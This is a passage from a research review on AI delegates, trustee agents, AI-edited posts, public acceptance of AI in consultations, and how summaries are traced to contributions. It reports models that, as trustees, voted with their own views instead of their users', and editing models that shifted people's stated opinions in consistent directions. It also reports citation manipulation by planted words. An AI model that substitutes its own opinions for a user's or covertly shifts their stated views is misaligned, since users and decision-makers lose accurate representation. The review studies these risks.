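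If the other person is instead a neighbour who wants 70%, both want more for buses than the default, so each benefits from what the other discloses and can save the effort of disclosing. If the neighbour discloses half and the resident nothing, their delegates ask for 60% and 50%, and the decision is 55%, although the average of what the two want is 75%. Chen and colleagues find that people on opposite sides of the default disclose more than people on the same side, and that the decisions reached for opposite-side pairs can come very close to those they would make in person.

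This puts groups at a disadvantage when their members agree with one another but not with the AI's default. Twelve people who care about wheelchair access might each assume that the others had explained it. The formal model covers only two people, but people in a larger group would probably be more tempted to rely on others. Someone whose view is close to the default can disclose nothing and still get a good result.

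Chen and colleagues also conclude that nobody discloses everything. That follows largely from their assumption that full disclosure carries an infinite penalty, so it is less of a discovery than their result about competition between opponents. Their theory, which they did not test on people, also assumes that a delegate becomes more faithful as it learns more, but longer profiles on Habermolt did not make opinions more distinctive. The kind of information may matter more than the amount. A five-minute conversation about the road could help the resident's delegate more than an hour-long one about her values in general.

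People may be better off overall with an imperfect delegate when participating in person would take a lot of time or effort. A parent who cannot attend a three-hour meeting might accept a decision slightly further from her preference in order to keep her evening free.

### When the delegate decides what is good for her

Designers can also build an agent as a trustee, which uses its own judgement about a person's interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* reports an experiment on how this affects votes. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters with varied backgrounds. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then voted on each voter's behalf. Experts broadly agree about some of the policies, such as adding fluoride to water, but not about others, such as raising the minimum wage.

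In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how well a yes or a no would serve the person, often as scores from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores with a discount:

*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose a new road would disrupt a resident's street at first but help her later, so that yes scores 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 over six periods, while no scores 50 in each. With *α* = 1, the future counts as much as the present, and yes wins 330 to 300. With *α* = 0.5, no wins about 98 to 77. The designer's choice of *α* can thus reverse the vote even when the estimates stay the same. A second version of the trustee used just two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term.

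The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy. On contested policies, trustees that emphasised the long term voted with the model's own view much more often than delegates did. The share rose from 63% for delegates to 83% for these trustees with GPT-4o, and from 57% to 72% with Claude Sonnet. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration was 59% among delegates and 92% among these trustees.

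The change was largest for people who disagreed with the model to begin with:

| Imaginary voters | Delegate's votes that match the model's own view | Trustee's votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trustees brought votes closer to expert opinion on policies where experts agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own views matched the experts' on all of these policies, so the experiment does not show whether the trustees reasoned well about people's interests or just moved towards the model's view. A fairer test would need policies on which experts agree and the model is wrong.

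The voters were imaginary, so nobody could check whether a delegate had predicted their vote correctly or a trustee had served them well. The four models are also old, and newer ones may express different views. The result still matters for any delegate that has to answer questions on which it doesn't know the person's opinion. If the resident's agent knows nothing about her opinion of road tolls and instead judges what would be good for her, it could easily present the model's opinion as hers. *From Delegates to Trustees* recommends that designers at least make clear to users when an agent departs from their stated preferences.

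### Small changes in the same direction

An error that hardly matters to one person can matter a great deal when many people use the same kind of software, because errors in the same direction don't average out. Suppose 10,000 delegates each misstate their owner's view by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors are independent and random in direction, the average view is off by about 10 / √10,000 = 0.1 points. If the delegates are each off by 3 points, all in the same direction, the average is off by 3 points.

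Language models make errors of the second kind even when they only edit. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve people's social media posts or turn their arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. They instructed the models to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text before and after the model rewrote it, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

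The researchers kept only rewritten posts that stayed on the author's side of the question, because few people would publish a post that contradicted them. Even so, the models shifted opinions in consistent directions, such as towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted opinions the same way. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted the direction of its edits (correlation 0.41). On atheism, for example, the models expressed favourable opinions but made people's posts less favourable.

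To see what could happen next, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of how opinions spread. At each step, a person's opinion becomes a mixture of the one they started with and the opinions they see their contacts express:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *λᵢxᵢ*(0) + (1 − *λᵢ*) Σ*ⱼ* *Wᵢⱼyⱼ*(*t*)

Here *λᵢ* is the person's stubbornness (unrelated to the *λ* in the disclosure model), *Wᵢⱼ* is the influence of contact *j*, and *yⱼ* is that contact's opinion after the AI has edited it. People react to the edited opinions and the AI then edits their reactions, so the shift builds up.

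In the simplest case, everyone is equally stubborn, each person exerts as much total influence as they receive, and the AI moves every opinion the same fraction of the way towards one point. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4 and the AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way to 0.7. One round of editing raises the average by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If *λ* = 0.3, the long-run shift is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 1.9 times as large, so the average eventually rises by nearly 0.06.

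Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated part of Twitter's real network, with about 80,000 users, using the edits the researchers had measured for one model. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts on abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the size of the original bias. The effect was largest when users were easily swayed. The simulations assume that people accept every edit and never react against it, and nobody has observed such a shift in a real network.

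The company that runs a system can also change its bias by changing a sentence in its instructions. The social network X has a button that asks its Grok model to explain a post. The researchers recreated this feature from X's published instructions and tried it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. The explanations backed the posts opposing abortion rights more often than those supporting them, by about 24 percentage points. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

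AI delegates have more freedom than an editor, because they write the whole opinion and often publish it before their owner has read it. The resident might accept a delegate that made her sound slightly keener on the road than she is. If it did the same to all her neighbours, each person would have little to complain about, but the council would overestimate support for the road.

### What a group of delegates agrees on

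Even if each opinion is accurate, the delegates still have to produce a joint statement. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others, using the opinions from ten discussions. For each agent, two language models judged whether a statement represented the agent's profile and opinion better than one that a single model had written from all the opinions at once. They also rated how easily an official could act on the statement, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. In the road consultation, "public transport matters" would score 1, while "the council must open a bus lane before the road opens" would score much higher.

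| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Ease of acting on it, 1–5 (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the statement (baseline) | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents propose and rank statements (Habermolt) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can be representative or practical, but that no method they tried was best at both. Few people object to a vague statement, but naming an actor and a deadline gives some of them a reason to. The two judges' ratings differ on how much specific wording reduces a statement's fit with agents' profiles. The GPT judge rated the specific statement a much worse fit than the baseline, while the Claude judge rated it a far better fit, nearly as good as Habermolt's own statement.

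Low and colleagues found that methods in which agents both write statements and vote on them did better than methods that separate the two jobs. They had expected trouble from combining the jobs, since an agent might write to win instead of expressing its user's view. The result is good evidence about the procedure but not about the users, because the judges compared the statements with what the agents had written. If the agents have already replaced their users' opinions with ones that resemble each other, a statement that suits all the agents is easy to find.

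### Accurate delegates, unequal influence

Some delegates may also have more influence than others. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They ran 5,947 discussions in which five agents, each representing an invented character, argued about how to divide a budget among four priorities on a topic such as deepfakes or privacy. Another model drafted the group's budget and revised it as the discussion went on.

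The researchers measured an agent's influence by how close the final budget came to its character's own preference. They added up the differences between the two budgets, halved the sum and subtracted the result from 100. If a character wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80 points.

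They randomly varied six things: how long the agent's messages were, how cooperative it was, how analytical it was, whether it stated its character's preferences in numbers (and whether it exaggerated them), when it spoke, and which model it ran on. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated numbers or spoke later. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Being more analytical made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less.

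A second experiment, with 6,000 discussions and only Google's Gemini models, found the same pattern and shows how large the effects are. For length and cooperativeness, the gains across the full range are calculated from the average effect per step.

| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity to its character's budget |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | about 3.4 points |
| Cooperativeness of 1 instead of 10 | about 3.1 points |
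| States preferences in numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaks fifth instead of first | about 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

The benefit of having a delegate at all was also small. The final budget's similarity to a character's preference averaged 75.0 points when the character had an agent in the discussion and 68.8 points when it did not, a difference of 6.2 points. Writing long messages instead of very short ones had more than half as large an effect as having an agent.

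Giving more weight to delegates that write more is unfair even if every delegate reports its owner's view perfectly. Suppose the resident wants 60% of a small transport fund to go to the bus lane and the shopkeeper wants 20%, with the rest going to parking. If their views count equally, the bus lane gets 40%. If the shopkeeper's delegate counts twice as much because it writes more, the bus lane gets (60 + 2 × 20) / 3 = 33%. The resident can't point to any error in how her view was reported, but it counted half as much as his because his delegate wrote more.

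Jarrett and colleagues' definition doesn't deal with this problem, because it compares the result with what would have happened if people had come in person. If the resident is shy and the shopkeeper is loud, faithful delegates would reproduce his advantage. A delegate that argued for her as forcefully as his did would give her a fairer share, but it would not meet the definition. Designers have to decide whether to copy the inequalities of an ordinary meeting or remove them.

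It is reasonable for some people to have more influence in a discussion, for example because they know more or have better arguments. But in the experiment, length and stubbornness helped while structured, logical argument did not, so the results give little reason to think the unequal influence was justified in this way. People who knew what worked would have an advantage, because they could make their delegates long-winded and stubborn. If everyone did this, the advantage would disappear and the discussions would be worse.

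Differences between models may be harder to notice than differences in style. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. In some versions of the market, the agents were randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more and saved buyers $2.45, and the median price was $12. But people rated the fairness of their deals almost identically with either model, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

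Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, whereas telling one to be uncooperative in the budget discussions did. Haggling over a snowboard is a different task from drafting a policy, and an experiment with 69 people could easily miss effects of a few per cent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that weaker models did worse in simulated sales. Sellers with a weaker agent earned 9.5% less on average, and buyers with one paid about 2% more.

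A platform could fairly easily remove some of these advantages by limiting message length, randomizing the speaking order and telling every agent to state its owner's preferences in numbers. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* suggests giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, though nobody has tested how this affects outcomes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals to give everyone a basic agent or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but suggests the problem will be hard to solve.

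The simplest remedy would be to run every delegate on the same model. That would stop people from buying more influence, but any bias in the model would then affect everyone in the same direction. The increase in shared bias may be modest, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies already lean in similar directions. The agents that users brought to Habermolt from outside also wrote opinions as similar to one another as those of the platform's own agents.

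## Do people accept being represented by AI?

Whether people accept an AI delegate is a separate question from whether it represents them well. In recent experiments, acceptance has depended a good deal on what the AI does, what the alternative is, and whether the study included people who would rather avoid it.

### Speaking through an agent

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, followed its simulated budget discussions with a preregistered experiment involving 746 Americans. Each participant went through three processes for drawing up the same kind of budget, in random order.

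In the first process, participants spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents playing other people, and another model drafted the budget. In the second, an AI delegate asked the participant an opening question and two follow-ups, then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and four AI characters and wrote the budget alone.

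Average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 was 7.6 for speaking in person, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also answered questions about fairness, such as whether they had influenced the outcome and whether the process was free of bias. Their answers did not differ significantly between speaking in person and having a delegate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so any fairness advantage of speaking in person was probably small.

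The study's headline figure is that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and speaking in person. This matches the result from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, but the study's other two measures of satisfaction give lower figures. The table below shows the effects in standard deviations, and its last column is calculated from them.

| Measure of satisfaction | Delegate's lead over the single AI | Lead of speaking in person over the single AI | Share of the gap closed |
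|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

Any such percentage also depends on the baseline's score. On the 10-point scale, delegates scored 0.8 points higher than the single AI, and speaking in person scored 1.5 points higher, so delegates closed 53% of the gap. If the single AI had scored one point lower, at 5.1, delegates would have closed 72% of the gap (1.8 of 2.5 points) with the same rating.

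Participants who spoke in person were also speaking to machines, as the researchers had told them beforehand. One participant found it difficult to keep up with "the AI bots". Participants split evenly when asked to compare having a delegate with joining a discussion among humans, but nobody in the study had taken part in such a discussion. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a delegate compares with a residents' meeting.

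### Accurate, but still not the same

Participants generally thought their delegate had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. But these judgements explained almost none of their preference for speaking themselves, so making delegates more accurate might do little to change that preference.

If nearly everyone rates their delegate as accurate, the ratings vary too little to explain much, so a study that included some bad delegates might find that accuracy matters more. The researchers also measured whether people felt accurately represented, which can differ from whether they were, as Fell found with agents for home energy use.

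Still, some participants' comments suggest that they missed something other than accuracy. One felt they "had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". This fits Lazar and Manuali's view that taking part has a value of its own. People also changed their preferred budgets slightly more when they spoke for themselves (15.4 percentage points on average) than when a delegate spoke for them (13.9). This isn't clearly a benefit, because the arguments that moved people came from AI characters.

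When asked about possible harms, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate the agents to influence the process. There is some basis for this worry, since stubborn and long-winded agents gained influence in the simulated discussions. Participants' own preferences could make the problem worse. Those who happened to get a less cooperative delegate were more favourable to having a delegate, relative to speaking for themselves, so a company selling AI delegates could please each customer by making its delegates stubborn.

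### The people who stay away

All 746 participants had agreed to take part in research and stayed to the end. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* that experiments like this miss people who would refuse to join a real discussion if they learned that AI was involved. They therefore asked people about joining before any discussion began.

The study's 1,850 respondents, chosen to resemble the German adult population, read descriptions of tasks in an online discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or choosing participants. Each person saw six of twelve tasks, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. When humans did the task, 47.4% were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected a good discussion was 56.9% with humans and 47.5% with AI.

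Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty". It was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it. People favourable enough to AI rated the AI version at least as highly as the human one. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference. Of the 761 people who had no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

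Even a penalty of 7 percentage points can change who takes part. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, half of whom distrust AI. With a human chair, 240 from each half would come to a discussion of the road. With an AI chair, the same 240 would come from the trusting half but only 160 from the other. Sceptics would then make up 40% of the meeting instead of 50%, and a satisfaction survey at the end would miss the 80 who stayed at home because of the AI chair. In Canada, people who distrusted AI were already among those whose responses were furthest from the official summaries. If they also stop responding, even an accurate summary of the responses could leave out their views.

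People who have used such systems are more positive. Stanford's online platform runs video discussions with software instead of a human moderator. The software manages the speakers and the agenda, and privately encourages quiet people to speak. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, report that participants were about as satisfied as those in comparable face-to-face discussions. They also describe a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups.

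The review *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that participants in tests of the Habermas Machine usually felt they had affected the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards an opinion.

These results are compatible with the German survey. Respondents in Germany judged a description, and some might have changed their minds after trying a real system. The satisfied participants had all chosen to take part. On the Stanford platform, people spoke for themselves while software moderated, so their satisfaction is better evidence about AI moderators than about AI delegates.

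The public also cares whether AI helps people or replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an older German experiment by Starke and Lünich on decisions in public administration. People saw AI as less legitimate than human decision-makers. They minded less when it supported officials, but consistently considered it illegitimate when it decided alone. In a Belgian experiment cited in the same review, general information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust. Their existing attitudes to privacy, government and AI mattered more, so a council would probably not win over sceptics by publishing general information about responsible AI.

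### Support for Consult, with conditions

Consult sorts responses and leaves the decisions to officials, a kind of supporting use that people find easier to accept. In May and June 2025, the British foundation Nesta worked with the tool's developers to find out what the public thought of it. Nesta brought together 144 people in 18 small groups. Each group met for about three and a half hours to watch videos about AI and Consult, discuss the benefits and risks, and vote.

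By the end, 60% felt positive about the use of Consult in public services and 18% felt negative. But only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, while 34% were not. 45% thought the benefits outweighed the risks. More than three-quarters still worried that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing what the developers planned to do about it. Many groups also disliked the government's reliance on an American company's model.

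Participants were comfortable because the task was narrow, people stayed involved and the tool made no decisions. When they could choose up to three safeguards, 85% chose human oversight. They wanted officials to check more responses when the subject was sensitive or local, which would include the road. More than half chose clear records and AI guidelines, and some wanted the guidelines to be mandatory, with consequences for breaking them. Groups were less sure about openness. Several thought the government should say it uses AI but worried this would put people off responding, much as the German survey suggests.

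Nesta treats this support as applying only to the tool that participants discussed. It says the developers should seek the public's acceptance again if officials stop approving the themes the AI finds, or if the tool starts making recommendations that affect how officials interpret the responses. This is sensible because a government could otherwise win approval for a sorting tool and later use that approval to justify one that comes closer to making decisions.

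However, the list of safeguards shaped the answers. It included only guidelines, staff training, transparency, record-keeping, monitoring and human oversight. None of these would let respondents see how the tool had classified their answers or dispute the classification. The 85% figure shows that people want officials to check the tool, but respondents were not asked whether they also wanted to check it themselves.

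Participants also judged Consult without seeing summaries of their own responses, and few knew much about consultations. Nesta took care to give them balanced information, but much of it came from the developers, who also reviewed the video scripts along with an AI expert. Over the session, the share who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%. Better knowledge, a favourable presentation or both could explain the rise.

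### When your side loses

It is easy to approve of a process before it produces a result you dislike. Political scientists use "losers' consent" to mean the willingness of people who did not get their way to accept the result as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could strengthen it.

The researchers asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half had previously spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw a visualisation of other people's views before learning the result. It placed each interviewed person on a chart by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Viewers could click on people to read about their lives and hear recordings from their interviews. Viewers who had been interviewed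 could also find their own place on the chart and dispute it. Participants therefore had both the interview and the visualisation, only the interview, only the visualisation, or neither, which allowed the researchers to separate the two effects.

Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them. The visualisation raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and people's sense that they understood the decision by 0.77. It may also have made them more willing to abide by the result, though that effect was smaller and less certain (0.34, *p* = 0.06). It did not change their opinions of the proposals.

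The interview mainly made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, and had no significant effect on trust by itself. It also weakened the effect of the visualisation, which raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not done the interview but by only 0.18 among those who had. The researchers suggest that people who had invested more in the process took defeat harder. One interviewee said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard." A council that interviews residents at length but doesn't show them what others said may make them feel heard without making them trust its decision.

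The groups had only 42 to 48 people each. The decisions also had no consequences, so people who lost a real decision might be less forgiving. The visualisation combined several features, including the spread of opinion, the life stories and the voices, so the experiment can't show which of them built trust.

### What acceptance is evidence of

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues arranged the majorities so that every participant lost. For each proposal, they prepared one group in which most people supported it and another in which most opposed it, then showed each participant the group whose majority disagreed with them. This was a reasonable way to study how people respond to losing, but it means that the visualisation increased trust in results the researchers had fixed in advance.

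One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real", but decided after hearing their own recording that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but that doesn't show that the recordings were chosen fairly. A council that wanted to build the road could likewise select real quotations from residents that favour it.

People can also feel better represented when nothing about their representation has changed. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026), 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool that summarises what members of the public have said at council meetings and links every statement to the original comment. The tool doesn't pass its users' own views to the council, but after using it, 46% agreed that their own voice was heard in local government, up from 28%.

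Some of this change may be well founded. The share of participants who correctly answered a question about how council meetings work rose from 53% to 74%, and more people thought that the speakers at meetings stood up for issues they cared about. A resident who learns that someone has already made her argument has a reason to feel better represented. But the study had no comparison group, and some participants may have just felt positive about a tool they had recently tried.

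Low acceptance is therefore more informative than high acceptance. If people say they would stay away, feel they have no agency or fear manipulation, a council learns who may be missing from its results and what it needs to fix. Even mistaken distrust keeps people from taking part. High acceptance may mean that the system works well, that people like the way it looks, or that they have not seen how it represented them.

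Each person has to authorise an AI delegate for themselves, so a majority can't do it on everyone's behalf. The 60% who felt positive about Consult can support its use as public policy, just as voters can support a tax, but their approval doesn't authorise a delegate for the 18% who felt negative.

Acceptance would be more meaningful if it came from people who had reason to complain and a way to do so. The council could show residents how it had recorded their views and answer their objections. After deciding on the road, it could ask those on the losing side whether it had understood them.

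## How can a statement be traced back to the people it speaks for?

A council that wants to show residents how it recorded their views needs links between what they wrote and what it published. Backward tracing follows these links from a sentence in the summary to the contributions behind it. Councillors mostly need this kind, because they want to know whether a sentence is true. Forward tracing follows these links from one person's contribution to the places it was used, if any. A resident who asked for a bus lane needs forward tracing to find out what happened to her response.

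### Why citations miss omissions

Suppose ten people answer the road consultation and a model summarises their responses in three sentences, each with citations.

| Sentence in the summary | Responses it cites |
|---|---|
| Residents want less traffic in the town centre. | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Several would like a bus lane. | 4, 5 and 6 |
| People who live near the route worry about noise. | 7 and 8 |

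Respondent 9 asks for ramps at the bus stops, and respondent 10 says the council should repair its existing roads first. An official who checks the citations opens eight responses, finds that they support all three sentences, and approves the summary. This check would have exposed an invented fourth sentence, such as "Most residents would accept a toll", because no response mentions a toll. But the official would not find responses 9 and 10 this way, because the summary does not cite them.

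To find responses without a link, someone has to check the full list of responses. A computer can do this instantly by reading the same eight links in the other direction. The summary scores three out of three on backward tracing and eight out of ten on forward tracing. A missing link isn't always a fault, since the response may be blank or off topic, but the council should be able to explain why it's missing. The coverage measure in the Canadian audit uses similar wording as a rough substitute for forward links.

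### A quotation for every topic

*Traceable by Design* describes a working system that links every topic it identifies to a quotation. The researchers ran it on 4,322 submissions to the European Commission's 2025 consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would deal with matters such as manipulative website design. The system splits long documents into paragraphs and sends each passage to a language model, which lists the topics the passage raises. For every topic, the model must copy at least one quotation from the passage without shortening or correcting it, and the software rejects any answer that lacks one. Another program then searches for each quotation in the source.

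The pipeline produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. Of the quotations, 99.1% matched the source exactly or almost exactly, and the model may have made up the other 190 or so. On a public dashboard, readers can go from a topic to the quotations, the paragraphs around them and the full submissions. A respondent can also trace forward from her own submission to the topics the model found in it.

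The pipeline also keeps a record of passages that the model never saw. It gives each paragraph from an attached document a score:

score = 0.55*ℓ* + 0.45*α* − 0.35*δ*

Here *ℓ* reflects the paragraph's length, *α* its share of letters and *δ* its share of digits, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The pipeline normally skips paragraphs that score below 0.5. Suppose a consumer group puts "Ban loot boxes now" on a line of its own, with *ℓ* = 0.05, *α* = 0.95 and *δ* = 0. The score is 0.0275 + 0.4275 = 0.455, so this clear demand would not reach the model unless a fallback rule for short documents applied. The researchers acknowledge that the score works badly for tables, lists of recommendations and short statements. The pipeline logs the paragraphs it skips, so other people can find what was left out.

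They can also check how the pipeline merged topics. The model mostly used seven preset categories but also created 1,458 labels of its own, including "Age Verification" and "Digital Ownership". Software and a manual review reduced these to 224, and the dashboard shows the labels before and after this merging.

The researchers have not yet evaluated the quality of the topics, and a high match rate only shows that the quoted words are in the source. The model is instructed to copy the smallest exact quotation that supports the topic. If a resident wrote "I oppose the road unless it includes a bus lane", the model could copy only "I oppose the road", which would match perfectly but misrepresent the resident. The dashboard displays the whole paragraph beside the quotation, so a careful reader would notice the condition, but someone who only counted quotations would not. The trace also ends at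 the topic, so a respondent cannot use it to find out whether the Commission changed anything because of her response.

### Following a comment into a plan

Hughes, Overney and colleagues (2025), in *Voice to Vision*, extend forward tracing to decisions. They built a website for a neighbourhood plan in a large American city. The plan had drawn 3,037 comments, which city planners could link to its goals and strategies. Each comment has a card that lists the parts of the plan that cite it, or marks it "uncited" and gives a reason, such as being outside the project's scope. About 15% of the comments were uncited.

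The reasons are useful because people can argue with them. If the council marked response 10 as outside the scope of a consultation on a new road, its writer could reply that the money for the road would come from the repair budget. Without the card, she could only suspect that nobody had read her response.

Hughes and colleagues recorded how people used the website over about two months and interviewed 17 members of the community. Only 35.7% of users opened the citations, and 19% moved between a comment and a part of the plan. One interviewee explained that residents would not go through 3,000 comments themselves but "wanna know somebody did". A trace can reassure people who never use it, but their confidence is justified only if someone else checks it. Several interviewees also found the plan's strategies vague, which limits what a resident can learn from a link between her comment and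 a strategy.

One of the planners did not want to have to tie every recommendation to something residents had said, because plans also depend on technical work. The concern is reasonable, since officials who needed a citation for every recommendation would be tempted to decide first and find a suitable comment afterwards.

### The participation ledger

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a Participation Ledger for communities that help shape an AI system used in public planning. The ledger would make links harder to alter and give them practical consequences. Each contribution gets an identifier and a record of what its author consented to and was paid. Anyone who changes the system must cite the contributions that prompted the change and attach a test that others can rerun.

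In Mushkani's example, people at a workshop notice that an image generator draws a waterfront promenade without continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records their concern, and the developers change the system's instructions and add a test with fixed prompts and a scoring guide. Version 1 passes the test, but version 2 fails, so a community representative issues a "voucher" that pauses the image generator until the developers fix it. The voucher works only if the organisation that uses the system has agreed to honour it, for instance in its contract with the supplier.

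To make tampering visible, each entry includes a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the entry's contents. It can also include the hash of the entry before it. If an official later edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next one. But this protects only what somebody has recorded. If an official cites three convenient comments and leaves out a fourth, the hashes still match. Mushkani recognises this risk and suggests that community representatives co-sign changes or block a release until the required links exist. Even then, the ledger records what developers say influenced them, which may differ from what actually influenced them.

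Nobody has deployed the ledger. Mushkani checked that sample entries fit the data format and examined the public documents of four urban AI projects. Three projects partially documented how contributions had led to changes, and one did not document this at all. Only one of the four gave its terms of payment. These gaps show why a ledger might be useful, but they don't show whether organisations would fill it in honestly.

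### Which responses shaped the sentence?

A link between a sentence and a participant's contribution can mean that the contribution supports the sentence or that it influenced the sentence. Zaghouani proposes measuring both. In his design, software would split a group statement into short clauses and store a weighted set of contributions for each one. The weights would combine how similar the contribution is to the clause, how often participants explicitly cited it, any notes from facilitators, and the result of a removal test. For that test, the software would delete the contribution, have the model rewrite the clause, and measure how much the clause changes. A participant might read that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced a clause, with a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09.

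As with coverage, two statements can score as highly similar even when they disagree. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports that a widely recommended embedding model gave "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a similarity of 0.9, so tracing by similarity could list people who oppose the road as sources for a clause in favour of it. Better measures may be possible, since *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that a fairly simple calculation can recover people's preferences from ordinary embeddings.

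Removal tests can miss people's influence when they agree. Responses 4, 5 and 6 all ask for a bus lane, so the summary would probably still mention one if the council deleted any one of them. Each would appear to have had no influence, even though the sentence exists only because of the three together. Across a consultation, the people who hold the most popular views would seem to have the least influence. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that hide part of a document to see whether a model's answer changes, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it in teams of AI agents.

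One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much each contribution adds across all the orders in which the contributions could arrive. The first of the three bus-lane responses to arrive adds the sentence, and the other two add nothing. Each arrives first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

The drawback is that an exact calculation could need a new summary for every subset of responses. Ten responses form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, and twenty form more than a million. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) reduces the computation by grouping similar documents, and tests this method on summaries of Amazon product reviews. Simpler shortcuts were inaccurate. Sharing the credit equally gave values that were off by more than 150% on average, and sharing it by relevance gave values that were off by more than 30%. *Sketching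 Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls it takes to approximate all the single-removal tests at once, which would save money but not solve the problem of duplicates.

Zaghouani estimates that his system would cost about $80 in model use for 5,000 participants and $800 for 50,000. With 50,000 participants, the removal tests alone would take about 18 hours. The system would also automatically check that every clause has at least one source with a confidence above 0.5. The three-sentence summary of the road consultation could pass this check without mentioning ramps. A separate check looks for minority groups that a statement covers poorly, but it would probably miss a view that only one person held.

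### Citations that point to the wrong place

Having the model cite its own sources takes much less work. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, which supports the sentence, from a faithful one, which points to a source the model used. A model can write a sentence first and then attach any source that looks suitable. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

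Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that adding a few words to a passage can make a language model cite it in place of another. They gave a small model five passages and a question, and had it cite one passage for each sentence of its answer. Then they copied four words of the answer into a passage the model had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

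This happened to 9% to 15% of the cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and to 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions that developers had trained to find correct answers did no better overall. The models have only about seven billion parameters, so the largest current models may be more reliable.

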